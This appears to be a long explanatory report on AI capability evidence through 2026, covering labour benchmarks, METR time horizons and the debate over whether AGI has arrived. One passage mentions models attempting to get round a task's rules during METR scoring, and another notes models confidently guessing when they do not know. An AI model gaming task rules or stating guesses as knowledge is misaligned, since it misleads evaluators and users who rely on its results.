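Models can learn temporarily from their context, the text they can read at one time. If a user explains a new filing system, the model can apply it for the rest of the session. But the context has a maximum length. Somebody who reads and writes 15,000 words a day goes through about 20,000 tokens, which would fill a context of one million tokens in 50 working days.

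A model may also make poor use of a long text that fits within its context limit. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested models by hiding a relevant sentence in a long text and asking a question that shared almost no words with that sentence. For instance, to answer which character had been to Dresden, a model had to find a sentence about someone who lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% with short texts to 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens.

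Learning a new subject from the context is harder for a model than finding a sentence in it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models material that was unlikely to be in their training data, such as invented rules and unfamiliar technical manuals, and tasks that depended on it. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The scoring was strict, since a solution had to meet every requirement on a list. The results also predate the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games with the help of a harness that preserved its reasoning.

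Notes that the harness saves between sessions work well for facts, plans and explicit rules, such as those Astra recorded in its games. They work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which of a client's complaints are serious. The model also has to recognise what is worth saving, find the right note later and use some of its limited context to read it. An experienced employee does much of this without effort, because practice has changed how they see the work.

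A released model doesn't learn from use, but later models in the same line can be trained on records of that use. The training data for Grok 4.6 included the Cursor records, for example, so earlier sessions could improve the new model. This process takes months and has to serve all users at once. It can make Grok better at programming in general, but it won't teach it how one office likes its reports.

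## Performance on real paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the most direct test is to give models jobs that clients have paid people to do. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of such projects to a professional standard. A year later, the best model completed about 40%. Results still vary greatly with the kind of work, and the tests leave out much of what a job involves.

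### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, game development, audio editing and data analysis. They took the professionals 29 hours on average, and half cost $200 or more. The researchers keep all but ten projects private to keep them out of models' training data.

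Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the majority says yes. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two judges who each rejected a random 97% of the work would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

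Grok 4 completed five of the projects (2.1%) and GPT-5 completed four (1.7%). Three months earlier, Musk had described Grok 4 as better than Ph.D. level in everything. Grok 4's five projects were also cheap, worth a total of $858 out of a possible $143,991.

The judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house might look different from one view to the next. Many failures happened because the agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant inspecting a building design or playing a game. The agents did best at audio editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

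### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table gives later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Results available by | Model | Projects completed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| October 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
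| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Clients would reject Astra's work four times out of five, so the description does not fit, at least for this kind of job.

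Better working conditions account for part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. The harness also included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, which partly made up for the first agent's failure to check its own work. But better conditions can't explain the whole rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software, and in Anthropic's table Fable 5.2 scored more than twice Fable 5.1's 17.9%.

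The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted this judge to match people's verdicts on earlier models, then had it assess newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are weak at operating such software for the same reasons that AI workers are. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

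Neither source gives a result for a Grok model newer than Grok 4, and the other evidence on Grok is narrower. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, gave models 21 programming tasks three times each. Grok 4.6 succeeded in 83% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 84% (one more run), and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92%. On a test involving the systems that companies use to manage sales and revenue, Snorkel AI lists Grok 4.6 in third place with 15.8%, while the leader scored 18.4%.

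### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

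Researchers give each model many tasks of different lengths, then fit a curve to its successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and σ is the logistic function, as in the formula behind Epoch AI's capability index. β determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%.

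*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was only 25 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.56, which gives the other predictions in the table.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
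| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The predictions for long tasks matter most for employment, and an employer would rarely accept a 50% success rate without checking the work.

Horizons have grown quickly, from about four minutes for GPT-4 to 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives four months as a possible doubling time for 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks of that length, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take.

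The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because it made the tasks look harder for people. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it scored attempts to get round a task's rules.

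### Tidy tasks and messy work

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a computer could score every task in the original set, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. A long horizon on such tasks may therefore be weak evidence of ability in work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

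*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, which is a large part of its own work, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

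The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on human time as a general measure of difficulty. Models' success rates on its projects did not fall as the time a person would need increased. Models failed at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. A 12-hour time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of all 12-hour jobs.

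*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for similar models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, Naam gives a projection of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The projections may account for some of this gap, because they convert scores on Epoch AI's capability index into horizons that METR never measured. Employees may also ask for things that no one could do. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 33-fold gap.

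### GDPval and the choice of tasks

OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval*, gives a much more favourable impression. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, based on their work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company. Experts compare the model's finished work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

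GPT-5.2's score of 71% consisted of 50% wins and 21% ties. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model succeeded 2.5% of the time.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Completed freelance projects | Experts' tasks based on their own work |
| Typical product | 3D models, videos, designs | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
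| Counted as success | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's | Experts prefer it or call it a tie |
| GPT-5.2's score | 2.5% | 71% |

Project length probably does not explain the gap, since longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were no harder for models than shorter ones. The type of product probably matters most. Models are better with text than with images, and they can check a spreadsheet more easily than an animation. Models also had worse software than professionals do, because programs such as Photoshop did not run on the testers' system. The index may therefore underestimate what a model could do with better tools.

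Language models can also struggle with office work, and high scores on GDPval don't extend to every spreadsheet task. On 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model a complete brief and everything it needs. In most jobs, people have to find out what the client wants, ask colleagues for information and revise the work after feedback. Mazeika and colleagues left projects that required client contact or teamwork out of the Remote Labor Index, and acknowledge that a model could complete every project in it and still do worse than people at other work. Brand and Burnham expect models that score highly on such tests to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time assigning and checking it.

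### Models inside organisations

Epoch AI tried a more direct test by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a single small research organisation, but it knows what it counts as good work, whereas outside judges of a freelance project have to infer what the client wants from the brief.

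Models can still be very valuable to an employer without meeting that standard. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that the company has produced more code per employee and closed more sales per salesperson since it adopted AI agents. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so human attention now limits how much the company can use the agents. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in showing that they raise output, but the shortage of attention is a less flattering finding, and it suggests that people still have to decide which results to trust.

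### Controlling robots

Much paid work is physical, such as cooking, building and nursing. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, and GDPval covers occupations done largely on a computer. But language models can control robots, and Anthropic has published results for four models on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark run in simulation.

| Model | RoboDojo Sim | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
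| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | 17.9% |

The four models rank in the same order on both tests, possibly because robot control and 3D design both depend on understanding how objects fit together in space. But with so few models, the match could easily be a coincidence, or Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 for each kind of task separately.

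Anthropic ran the robot tests itself, including the one on its competitor's model, so the comparison with Astra needs independent confirmation. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is large enough to suggest real progress in simulated control. Physical work is harder to judge from such a test, because simulators only approximate how objects slip, bend and break. A robot in someone's kitchen also has to be reliable from the first attempt, without the thousands of nearly harmless failures that a simulator allows.

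## The dispute over whether this is general intelligence

Researchers who accept the same test results still disagree about whether those results show general intelligence. Some think AGI arrived years ago, and some think a few parts are missing. Others think language models are the wrong route, or that the question has no good answer. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman gave no argument when they declared AGI in September 2026, but several philosophers and scientists have made arguments detailed enough to test.

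### The case that AGI is already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models are general in five ways: their topics, their tasks, their kinds of input, their languages, and their ability to follow instructions for tasks their designers never imagined. They considered the last especially important because it extends a model's range from anything in its training data to anything a person can describe. Earlier systems, such as MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, did only one job. They compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

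The comparison with ENIAC supports the essay's claim less than it seems to. With enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can run any program, so ENIAC's successors mainly had to be faster, larger and more reliable. Nobody has shown that the same is true of language models. For instance, extra computing time doesn't let a model with fixed weights learn an office's habits over several months. The essay also limits its claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results they can measure. It establishes breadth at a modest level, which Morris and colleagues called "Emerging AGI" in the same year. The two groups differ mainly over whether breadth is enough for a system to be called AGI.

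Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, had much better models to point to and made a stronger claim. The four academics work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. (One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen of the Turing-test study.) Their argument is an inference to the best explanation:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, so it can't require perfection, mastery of every subject or revolutionary discoveries.
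2. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer their intelligence from what they say and do.
3. The best language models behave in comparable ways.
4. The same inference should therefore apply to them.

According to Johnson's article for UC San Diego, Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence for the third step into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They judged that models had reached the lower two tiers.

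Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reports that the evidence cited for human-level intelligence includes GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test and readers' preference for AI literary texts. But GPT-4.5 got that score only when it was given a persona, and trained writers preferred the AI passages only after the models were fine-tuned. The mathematical evidence has become far stronger since February.

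### Five objections and their answers

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that the models do solve new problems. When their commentary appeared, a reader of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, replied that models can interpolate between known examples but not extrapolate beyond them, and that there was no reason to expect original proofs from them. Three months later, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture.

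Another reader of the blog doubted that the distinction was useful. If a new text has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each of 1,000 independent features, its chance of falling within the range on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Almost any new text therefore requires extrapolation in this sense. Critics can no longer say that a model can't go beyond its training data, though they can still ask how far beyond it the model can go.

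A second objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who got there in a year. This is true of their chess, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the faster learner to do better, and general intelligence is supposed to cover unfamiliar games. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so Chen and colleagues are assuming that he is wrong without giving a reason. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 would be a better answer to the objection.

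The third objection is that models have no body. In passages quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues say this objection reflects a bias in favour of humans. They argue that people would regard a bodiless alien that communicated by radio as intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, a reader who replied there, pointed out a conflict with their own description of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, since controlling a body also takes cognition.

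Will Conner, another reader, added that Hawking did have a body, and that people usually require one because an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. A coding agent gets some of that feedback from software when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. This is much narrower than the feedback a child gets from handling objects, but it shows that a system can get feedback without a body.

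The fourth objection is that models lack agency. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, but say general intelligence doesn't require this. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A reader of Leiter Reports argued that this fails for the "general" part of general intelligence, because in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so whoever decides what is worth doing supplies an essential part of the intelligence. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a blog post that accepts much of the Nature argument, also expresses reservations about agency.

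The lack of agency may be partly a design choice. Companies have a practical reason to build models that wait for instructions, since customers want predictable products, and researchers have built experimental agents that choose their own goals. Under some definitions, the lack still matters. A model that answered every question but never started anything could meet the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses an educated adult's abilities as the standard, but not the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

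Finally, critics object that models make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases and often state their errors with confidence. One reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge runs out and tends to make her mistakes there, whereas a model's mistakes are hard to predict. Hallucination tests support this for some models but not others. GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it doesn't know an answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon rarely does. Poor judgement about what one knows is therefore a defect of particular models but doesn't seem to be inherent to all language models.

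### Whether output is enough

These five answers all rely on the second step of the argument, that behaviour is the right evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked that step in comments on both blogs. A machine that only looked up replies in a table covering every possible typed conversation would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin argues that intelligence is not simply a matter of output, and that what we know about where the output came from is relevant evidence. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing imitations.

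Maudlin is right that the table refutes any definition of intelligence as good output alone, but it is a weaker objection to treating good output as evidence of intelligence. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token messages, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no such table can exist. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. But a real system that replies well to new messages must work out its replies by some more compact method, and the question becomes what that method is.

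In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know enough to explain what language models produce, because engineers designed them and they work by statistical prediction of the next token. Human intelligence, by contrast, is a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands, so when we explain a person's behaviour by intelligence, no rival explanation is available. Vannacci therefore rejects comparing people and models by their outputs as if both were black boxes, since only people are. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle.

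The weak point is the word "enough". Pre-training on prediction explains why the weights have the values they do, but not how the network uses them. Similarly, natural selection explains why people have brains, but not how they do algebra. Anthropic's researchers had to run experiments to find out how Claude got from "Dallas" to "Austin". Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

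Vannacci's standard of proof is also too high. He would accept a system as AGI if its known mechanism could not fully account for its cognitive behaviour. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so no computer could meet this standard, yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. And people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Only Maudlin's more modest version of the objection holds up, which is that background knowledge matters, such as whether a model has practised on similar questions.

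Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also reply to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, using evidence from experiments. In 1964, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and the pigeons could do the same with new photographs. Few would conclude that pigeons reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and people judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even when the text they were given described the matter as uncertain.

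This result is useful, but it is a difference in behaviour. The researchers found it by recording confidence as well as verdicts, so it is a stronger reason to improve behavioural tests than to abandon them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticise judging by behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with their appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original meaning of AGI. That definition counts only the rewards an agent collects across environments and ignores how the agent works inside.

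One part of their reply is now out of date. They said that models struggled with long-horizon reasoning, and that the Erdős problems solved by early 2026 showed models quickly searching for and recombining known techniques. This was a fair description of those results, some of which turned out to be in the literature already, but it is harder to apply to the later proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Their observation that models depend on people to choose tasks and evaluate results has held up better, as the shortage of human attention at Anthropic suggests.

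### Real progress with parts missing

Many researchers reject both the claim that AGI is here and the claim that language models can't lead to it. A reader of Leiter Reports who has written a book on the subject holds that models have mastered some aspects of human intelligence, including some extrapolation, but have barely started on others, which may depend on a "messy biological body" or lived emotional experience. It is hard to predict which gaps will last. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) proposes asking whether developers can close each gap within the current approach or whether it is structural, meaning that the approach can't close it.

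Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the missing part is generalisation. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student will beat one who got good after only 100 hours, but the second will probably have the better career. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to take another 5 to 20 years. Joscha Bach pointed to the same weakness when he complained that an intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet.

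Two co-founders of DeepMind have stressed other gaps. Shane Legg told Patel in 2023 that language models have a kind of working memory in the text they are reading and lasting knowledge in their weights, but nothing in between that quickly stores particular experiences. Demis Hassabis has named long-term planning, memory and true invention. His test of invention is whether a system that knew only what Einstein knew could come up with general relativity. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, argued in 2023 that improving language models step by step would not produce it, though they could be useful components of a larger system.

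Some items on these lists have held up better than others. Models are much better at planning than they were in 2023, and specialists have used ideas from their mathematical results. No model comes close to passing Hassabis's test, which requires a new physical theory, but very few physicists would pass it either. Vision is improving too. In February 2026, a reader of Leiter Reports who works on computer vision predicted that models would overcome their visual errors within one to three years, reasoning that developers had added vision to language models late and given it low priority. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* is consistent with that prediction.

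Memory has changed least, though better notes and summaries have reduced the effects of the gap. Sutskever's point about generalisation is the hardest to settle, because outsiders don't know how much practice a model has had. Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games would be strong evidence against him if it had never seen anything like them, but would be consistent with his argument if it had practised on thousands of similar games.

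### LeCun and Marcus on the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to develop an alternative at his start-up, AMI. He wants to build systems that learn world models from the physical world and use them to predict the results of their own actions.

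His best-known argument is a calculation, which he repeated in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on 30 November. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens are 90 terabytes, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

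16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text can never produce human-level AI.

The two totals in LeCun's comparison are about equal, so it can't show that models have too little data. His claim must be that they have the wrong kind. Raw bytes are a poor measure of this, because two successive moments of a child's view of a room are nearly identical, while people write text to record what they think is worth telling. Children who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence, although they can learn from touch, hearing and movement. LeCun's conclusion also concerns systems trained only on text, but the leading models now learn from images and from practice in software environments as well.

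LeCun's other evidence is harder to dismiss. In a speech in Seoul on 12 October, reported by IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he noted that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere without human help. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the teenager starts with more than 15 years' experience of moving objects, but LeCun thinks language models lack that very experience. He granted that they excel at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to such work involving predictable sequences. That explanation is weak for a long new proof, which nobody could have predicted. A better one is that work in these fields is easy to check. This fits his point about the physical world just as well, since a robot can't easily test a million ways of carrying a glass.

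At least one of LeCun's predictions has failed. In a 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Ordinary chatbots have answered such questions correctly for years. LeCun was right that robots would lag far behind chatbots, but he underestimated how much a system can learn about the physical world from descriptions. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and should run physical simulations to develop intuition before they derive formulas. His proposal would add to language models, not necessarily replace them.

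Gary Marcus's main objection is unreliability. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. His record against Musk is good so far. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In October 2025, even the best agent failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and says Musk never replied.

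Marcus (2026) reviewed his own predictions in *The great Generative AI unraveling* on 13 November. He had warned in 2023 that companies using similar methods and data would end up with similar products, that OpenAI would lose its lead, and that price wars would keep profits low. He says this has largely happened. The close scores of GPT, Claude and Gemini on many benchmarks fit the first two predictions. But the predictions are weak evidence about intelligence, since several companies could all build AGI and still drive one another's prices down.

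On reliability, Marcus acknowledges the argument that models are improving but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the money investors are spending. This is a much weaker claim than that the approach can't work. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on *Humanity's First Exam*, so the reliability of language models can improve. GPT-6.2 Astra would still make too many errors for work that nobody checks.

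### A claimed proof that it can't be done

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove mathematically that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic machine. Such a proof could settle the dispute whatever the test results. They conclude that any AI engineers build in the near future is at best a "decoy".

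The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw as many examples as she likes from some source. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She needs a method that finds a program A, of limited length, that does slightly better than chance in new situations:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the subset that would count as human-like in s, and ε is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better than that.

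The next step links Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. Given strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, the problem is to decide which of two cases holds: either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does meaningfully better than chance. If Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any source of examples, she could run it on these strings. Finding a program that beat chance would show that the first case held, and failing to find one would point to the second. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

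Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the words "any source". The proof rules out a method that learns from every source a computer can efficiently sample, including sources designed to look random. Ingenia needs a method that learns from only one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the method Ingenia needs.

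The same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet" without changing the mathematics. Neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to sort pictures into dark and bright ones.

Repairing the argument would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. One could try to show that people sometimes carry out procedures, such as those used in secret codes, that are impossible to infer from their results. Guerzhoy replies that few people can do this in their heads, and that learning becomes easier if the examples include the steps they write on paper. His reply shows that the theorem gives no reason to think human-like AI is unlearnable, though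 he doesn't claim that it is learnable.

### Surveys of researchers

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. The question's wording doesn't separate the view of LeCun and Marcus, which people often cite this figure to support, from Sutskever's or Legg's. Someone who thinks language models need one more idea, perhaps a better form of memory, would also answer "unlikely".

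It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which were a few months old when the survey came out. Respondents could have counted them as more scaling or as something new. They had not yet seen an Olympiad gold medal or GPT-5, so the survey records opinion from before most of the evidence of 2025 and 2026.

Forecasts depend even more on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar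 survey in 2022.

### Whether the question makes sense

We would expect inconsistent answers if "general intelligence" had no definite meaning. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) mentions that many people consider their dog more intelligent than ChatGPT. A dog can find its way around a park but can't multiply, so the ranking depends on which abilities count.

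Computer science has an exact idea of a general machine, the universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, writing at Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied this idea to intelligence, and notes that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's 1950 paper after the title. Psychologists also have an exact idea of generality, the general factor, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* remarks that the AI debate has mostly ignored it. But the general factor describes a pattern across many test-takers and has no threshold that a single model could cross.

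Chen and colleagues answer that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. People clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. Most vague words cause little trouble because new cases usually resemble old ones. A reader of Leiter Reports imagined an exception, in which aliens arrive whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People could argue forever about whether this was a game, since it is a form of play but involves no choices. Language models pose the same kind of problem because they can do advanced mathematics without being able to remember yesterday, while the word "intelligence" developed among people who could do both.

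Another reader asked whether the intelligent thing is supposed to be GPT-5, one conversation with it, or everything the company's computers are doing. Testers face this question in practice. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 when the same model was run in different harnesses.

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that researchers replace the term with more specific goals. That is good advice for choosing research projects, but the question of generality still matters because employers, governments and investors need to know whether success at one kind of work predicts success at another.

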